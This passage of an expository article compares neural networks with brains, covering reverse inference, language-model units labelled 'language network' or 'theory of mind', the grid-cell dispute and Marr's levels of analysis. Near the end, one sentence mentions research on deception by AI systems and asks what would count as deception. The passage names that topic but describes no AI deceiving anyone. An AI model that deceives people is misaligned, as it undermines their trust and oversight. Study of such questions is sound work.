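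- Zero is the lowest rate a cell can have, but it is the middle of that coordinate's range. Setting the coordinate to zero is therefore not like silencing a cell.

Another difference is that convolutional networks use the same weights at every position in an image, and transformers use the same weights for every token. Removing a channel that detects curves therefore removes that detector from the whole image, whereas damage to a small part of the visual cortex removes many kinds of detection from one part of the visual field. Ablating a channel is more like killing every cell of one type than like a stroke.

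Brains and language models also run and learn differently. According to The Transmitter, researchers think the brain's language areas contain many feedback loops, while a language model passes information in one direction, from input to output. A model that learns to predict internet text can also benefit from units for web addresses and computer code, which a child doesn't need. The difference in how much language they learn from may matter less than people assume. Eghbal Hosseini, in Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory, found that models become proficient after about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of ten.

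### Reverse inference and labels

In neuroscience, reverse inference means concluding from activity in part of the brain that a person was using a particular mental process. Russell Poldrack analysed the problem in 2006 with Bayes' theorem:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

An ordinary experiment estimates how likely the activity is given the process. To reason backwards, one also needs to know how common the process is and how often the activity occurs without it. Poldrack used a database of imaging studies to work this out for Broca's area, which many people associate with language. The area was active in about 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8.5% of those that didn't. If language is as likely as not to be involved, the probability after seeing the activity is

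(0.19 × 0.5) / (0.19 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

This is some evidence for language, but not much.

Units in a model can be even less informative. In the model with simulated tissue, the theory of mind network had a d′ of only 0.15. Suppose a unit with that d′ counts as active when its response is above the midpoint of the two conditions' averages. It will be active for 53% of the stories about beliefs and 47% of the control stories, so seeing it active raises the probability that a story is about beliefs from 50% to 53%. For the language network's d′ of 1.39, the same calculation gives 76%. Combining many units would help if their errors were fairly independent.

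It is easier to measure how often units are active when a given process isn't needed in artificial networks than in brains, because a researcher can run the same network on thousands of other tasks and record the activity of those units.

Labels can lead readers to make a reverse inference that no one has stated. "Language network" is a reasonable name in humans, because their language regions seem to do little besides process language. When researchers apply the name to units in a language model, readers will probably assume that those units serve only language, which the localizer studies did not establish.

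The name "theory of mind units" is riskier because it suggests the model works out what people believe. Those units mattered about as much for tracking which objects are in which boxes as for tasks about beliefs. "Units that respond more strongly to false-belief stories" is a clumsier name, but it describes what the researchers measured.

### Grid cells in networks that navigate

People also reason in the other direction, from artificial networks to brains. One of the longest disputes about such reasoning concerns grid cells, which researchers discovered in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain area that sends input to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires whenever the animal is at one of many places that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. The cells come in a few groups, again called modules. All cells in a module have the same pattern, but shifted relative to one another.

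*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews strong evidence that animals use grid cells for path integration, or tracking their position by adding up their own movements. In one experiment, removing a type of receptor from mice disrupted their grid cells but spared other cells that respond to location, and the mice became worse at path integration.

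In 2018 two teams trained artificial networks to do path integration and reported grid-like units. One team wrote that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". This seemed to explain why brains have grid cells, since a network trained only to navigate had apparently developed the same solution.

*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested how generally networks trained to navigate develop grid cells, using more than 11,000 networks. Each network received the starting position and velocities of a simulated animal in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to report where the animal was. A network counted as having learned to navigate if its average error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a sufficiently grid-like activation pattern. Most networks learned to navigate,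 but few had such a unit.

Whether grid cells developed depended on how the network had to report the position. Networks that reported ordinary coordinates did not develop them. Neither did networks that had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, whose response peaks at one spot and falls off with distance in a bell curve. Grid patterns appeared when each simulated place cell also had a ring of inhibition around its preferred spot, a feature that real place cells don't have.

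Some mathematics explains why the ring matters. Along one dimension, a response with a centre of width 1 and an inhibitory surround of width 2 could be

f(x) = exp(−x²/2) − ½ exp(−x²/8)

Any such curve is a sum of waves. The strength of the wave with frequency k is proportional to

F(k) = exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²)

A plain bell curve has only the first term, which is greatest at k = 0, where there is no wave. With the surround, F is zero at k = 0 and greatest at k ≈ 0.96, a wavelength of about 6.5. Learning waves of that length helps a network reproduce such responses, and waves in several directions can combine into a grid. Doubling both widths doubles the wavelength, so the choice of target also determines the spacing of the grid.

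The experimental results were consistent with this. Grid spacing grew with the width of the target. Almost every network learned a single module, whereas animals have several, with spacings that differ by a factor of about 1.4. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells several preferred spots of different sizes, as real ones often have, the networks navigated just as well but had no grid cells.

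Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that these results were exactly what their theory predicted. They set out the theory in full in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023). They had trained three kinds of network there, and all three behaved alike:

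- With broad place cells and no surround, they learned square grids.
- With a surround, they learned irregular patterns.
- With a surround and activations that could not be negative, they learned hexagonal grids.

The reply is a good answer to the charge that the result is an accident, but a weaker defence of the claim that navigation produces grid cells, because one of the three networks did not navigate.

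In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) responded that they objected to choosing targets that produce grids and then presenting the grids as a natural result of path integration, and had never objected to tuning a network's settings. The 2023 theory paper's highlights do credit path integration and nonnegative firing without mentioning the surround, although its short summary calls the surround essential. Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the theory's accuracy because, even with settings that should have worked, networks developed grids only occasionally, and some had square and hexagonal patterns at once.

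By 2026 the case for path integration had become stronger. Dorrell and Whittington explain that targets with a surround produce hexagonal patterns without path integration, but the patterns of different units are rotated by about 30 degrees relative to one another, which doesn't happen in animals. Adding path integration lines the patterns up. This is probably because units whose patterns are shifted copies of one another make position easy to update. If one is active and the animal steps north, the same unit always activates next, wherever the animal is.

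The number of modules depends on how the training objective rewards telling positions apart. A linear objective keeps rewarding the network for separating positions that are already easy to distinguish. A nonlinear one stops, so the network works on positions it still confuses. When units are scarce and activations can't be negative, the best codes are as follows:

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
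|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular preferred spots | Several modules of grid cells |

Ordinary place cells are best in every case when there are plenty of units. Only two models had produced several aligned modules without having them built in, and both used an objective that Dorrell and colleagues had proposed.

Even a network with convincing grid units may not use them to navigate. In recurrent networks of the usual design, units with striped patterns did the path integration, and the networks could navigate without their grid units. In animals, the evidence suggests that grid cells work with partner cells that also respond to the direction of movement. Hand-designed models use the same arrangement, and the connections researchers have since measured between such cells match it. The trained networks reproduced the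 tuning of grid cells but apparently not the mechanism.

A good match with brain recordings did not reveal these problems. One team had reported that regression from such networks predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the scores partly reflect how many dimensions a network's activity has, since more dimensions give a regression more to work with. They measured this with the participation ratio:

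PR = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

Each λ is the variance in one of the main directions of the activity. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.6. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse data better, and other groups found a similar relationship in macaque vision and human hearing. This is only a correlation, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, but it is a reason to compare models with similar numbers of dimensions.

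Grid-like units are also weak evidence that a network navigates. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid-like behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks, and took this as a sign that grids are an effective code. The result also means that the probability of finding such units without navigation isn't small, and reverse inference tends to ignore this probability.

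Schaeffer and colleagues argue that matching a brain's responses doesn't reveal what the brain is optimising, because different objectives can lead to the same solution. They add that even the right objective may not produce the brain's responses, since one objective can have several solutions.

### Similarities that hold up

Edge detectors are a better case for the analogy. Like the visual cortex of cats, image networks regularly develop edge detectors, usually in their first layers, with curve detectors soon after. In a classic study, a model that had to describe natural photographs using few active units at a time learned filters resembling cells in the primary visual cortex. Brains and networks probably both develop edge detectors because of the structure of the images they process. The second and third premises of the argument are therefore much easier to defend for edge detectors than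 for grid cells. Lindsay also describes a network in which units became more selective for orientation at the same time as the network got better at handling new images. Ablation confirmed that the selectivity contributed to its performance.

Researchers have found a specialisation in a neural network before anyone found it in the brain. The Transmitter reports that Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some of its later units harmed either face or object recognition, but not both. The team then trained a network on food. They expected no specialisation, because nobody had found any for food in the visual cortex, but it appeared. Other teams later discovered areas of the human brain that specialise in food. One case doesn't show how often network results anticipate findings about the brain, but because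 the network result came first, nobody could have designed the network to match the brain finding.

Agreement between models may help show when comparing them with brains is worthwhile. Fedorenko and Hosseini chose sentences that language models represent differently from one another, and none of the models matched human brain responses to them. On sentences where the models agreed, they also matched the brain responses.

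Schaeffer and colleagues also expect some similarities to be common. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs needs some representation of round red objects. But the researchers see little reason to expect two such systems to spread that representation over individual units in the same way unless the systems share more specific constraints.

### How much to borrow

Researchers who seem to disagree about the value of comparing networks with brains are often answering different questions. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that image networks are poor models of how people see, partly because researchers can't tell from a high score which features produced the match. They want researchers to change one feature at a time and test whether people and networks respond alike. They object to using networks to explain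 brains, but they recommend running a neuroscientist's kind of experiment on networks.

Lindsay is more optimistic about networks as models of the brain but says they leave out most of the physiology of cells. Networks are therefore most useful for studying how a system represents and transforms information. Finding a mechanism in a network gives only indirect evidence that brains use it too, so it still has to be tested in experiments on brains.

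He and colleagues want to borrow in the other direction, using neuroscience to study artificial networks. They organise their proposals by the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. A cash register, for example, performs addition (the computational level). It might use decimal or binary numbers and a rule for carrying digits (the algorithmic level), and it might be built from gears or silicon (the implementation level). For a language model, a computational claim might be that it completes sentences grammatically, an algorithmic claim that it finds the subject and then matches the verb to it, and an implementation claim that particular neurons encode the subject's number. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

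He and colleagues think research on AI deception has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational question of what would count as deception in an AI system. A 2024 position paper by Martina Vilas and colleagues also recommends Marr's levels. He and colleagues say that paper focuses more on the overall scientific approach, while theirs concentrates on methods and findings. Both papers emphasise that the levels constrain one another. If the proposed neurons could not carry out the proposed algorithm, at least one of the two claims is wrong.

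Borrowing research methods from neuroscience is the easiest kind of borrowing to defend, because it doesn't require networks to resemble brains. Separating levels of analysis, choosing controls and testing a prediction on new data are useful for studying any complicated system. Naming part of a network after a brain region requires much more similarity than researchers have usually shown.

Others hope that neuroscience will help people build AI as well as interpret it. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) calls neuroscience a long-standing driver of progress in AI and urges investment in research that combines the fields. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, signed it. In an October 2026 interview, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, he discusses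 how the fields diverged and where they might still meet. According to the magazine's summary, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still offer new insights for AI in the long term. Neuroscience could help AI even if no unit in a language model works like a brain cell, because an idea from the brain can improve a design without making the result brain-like.
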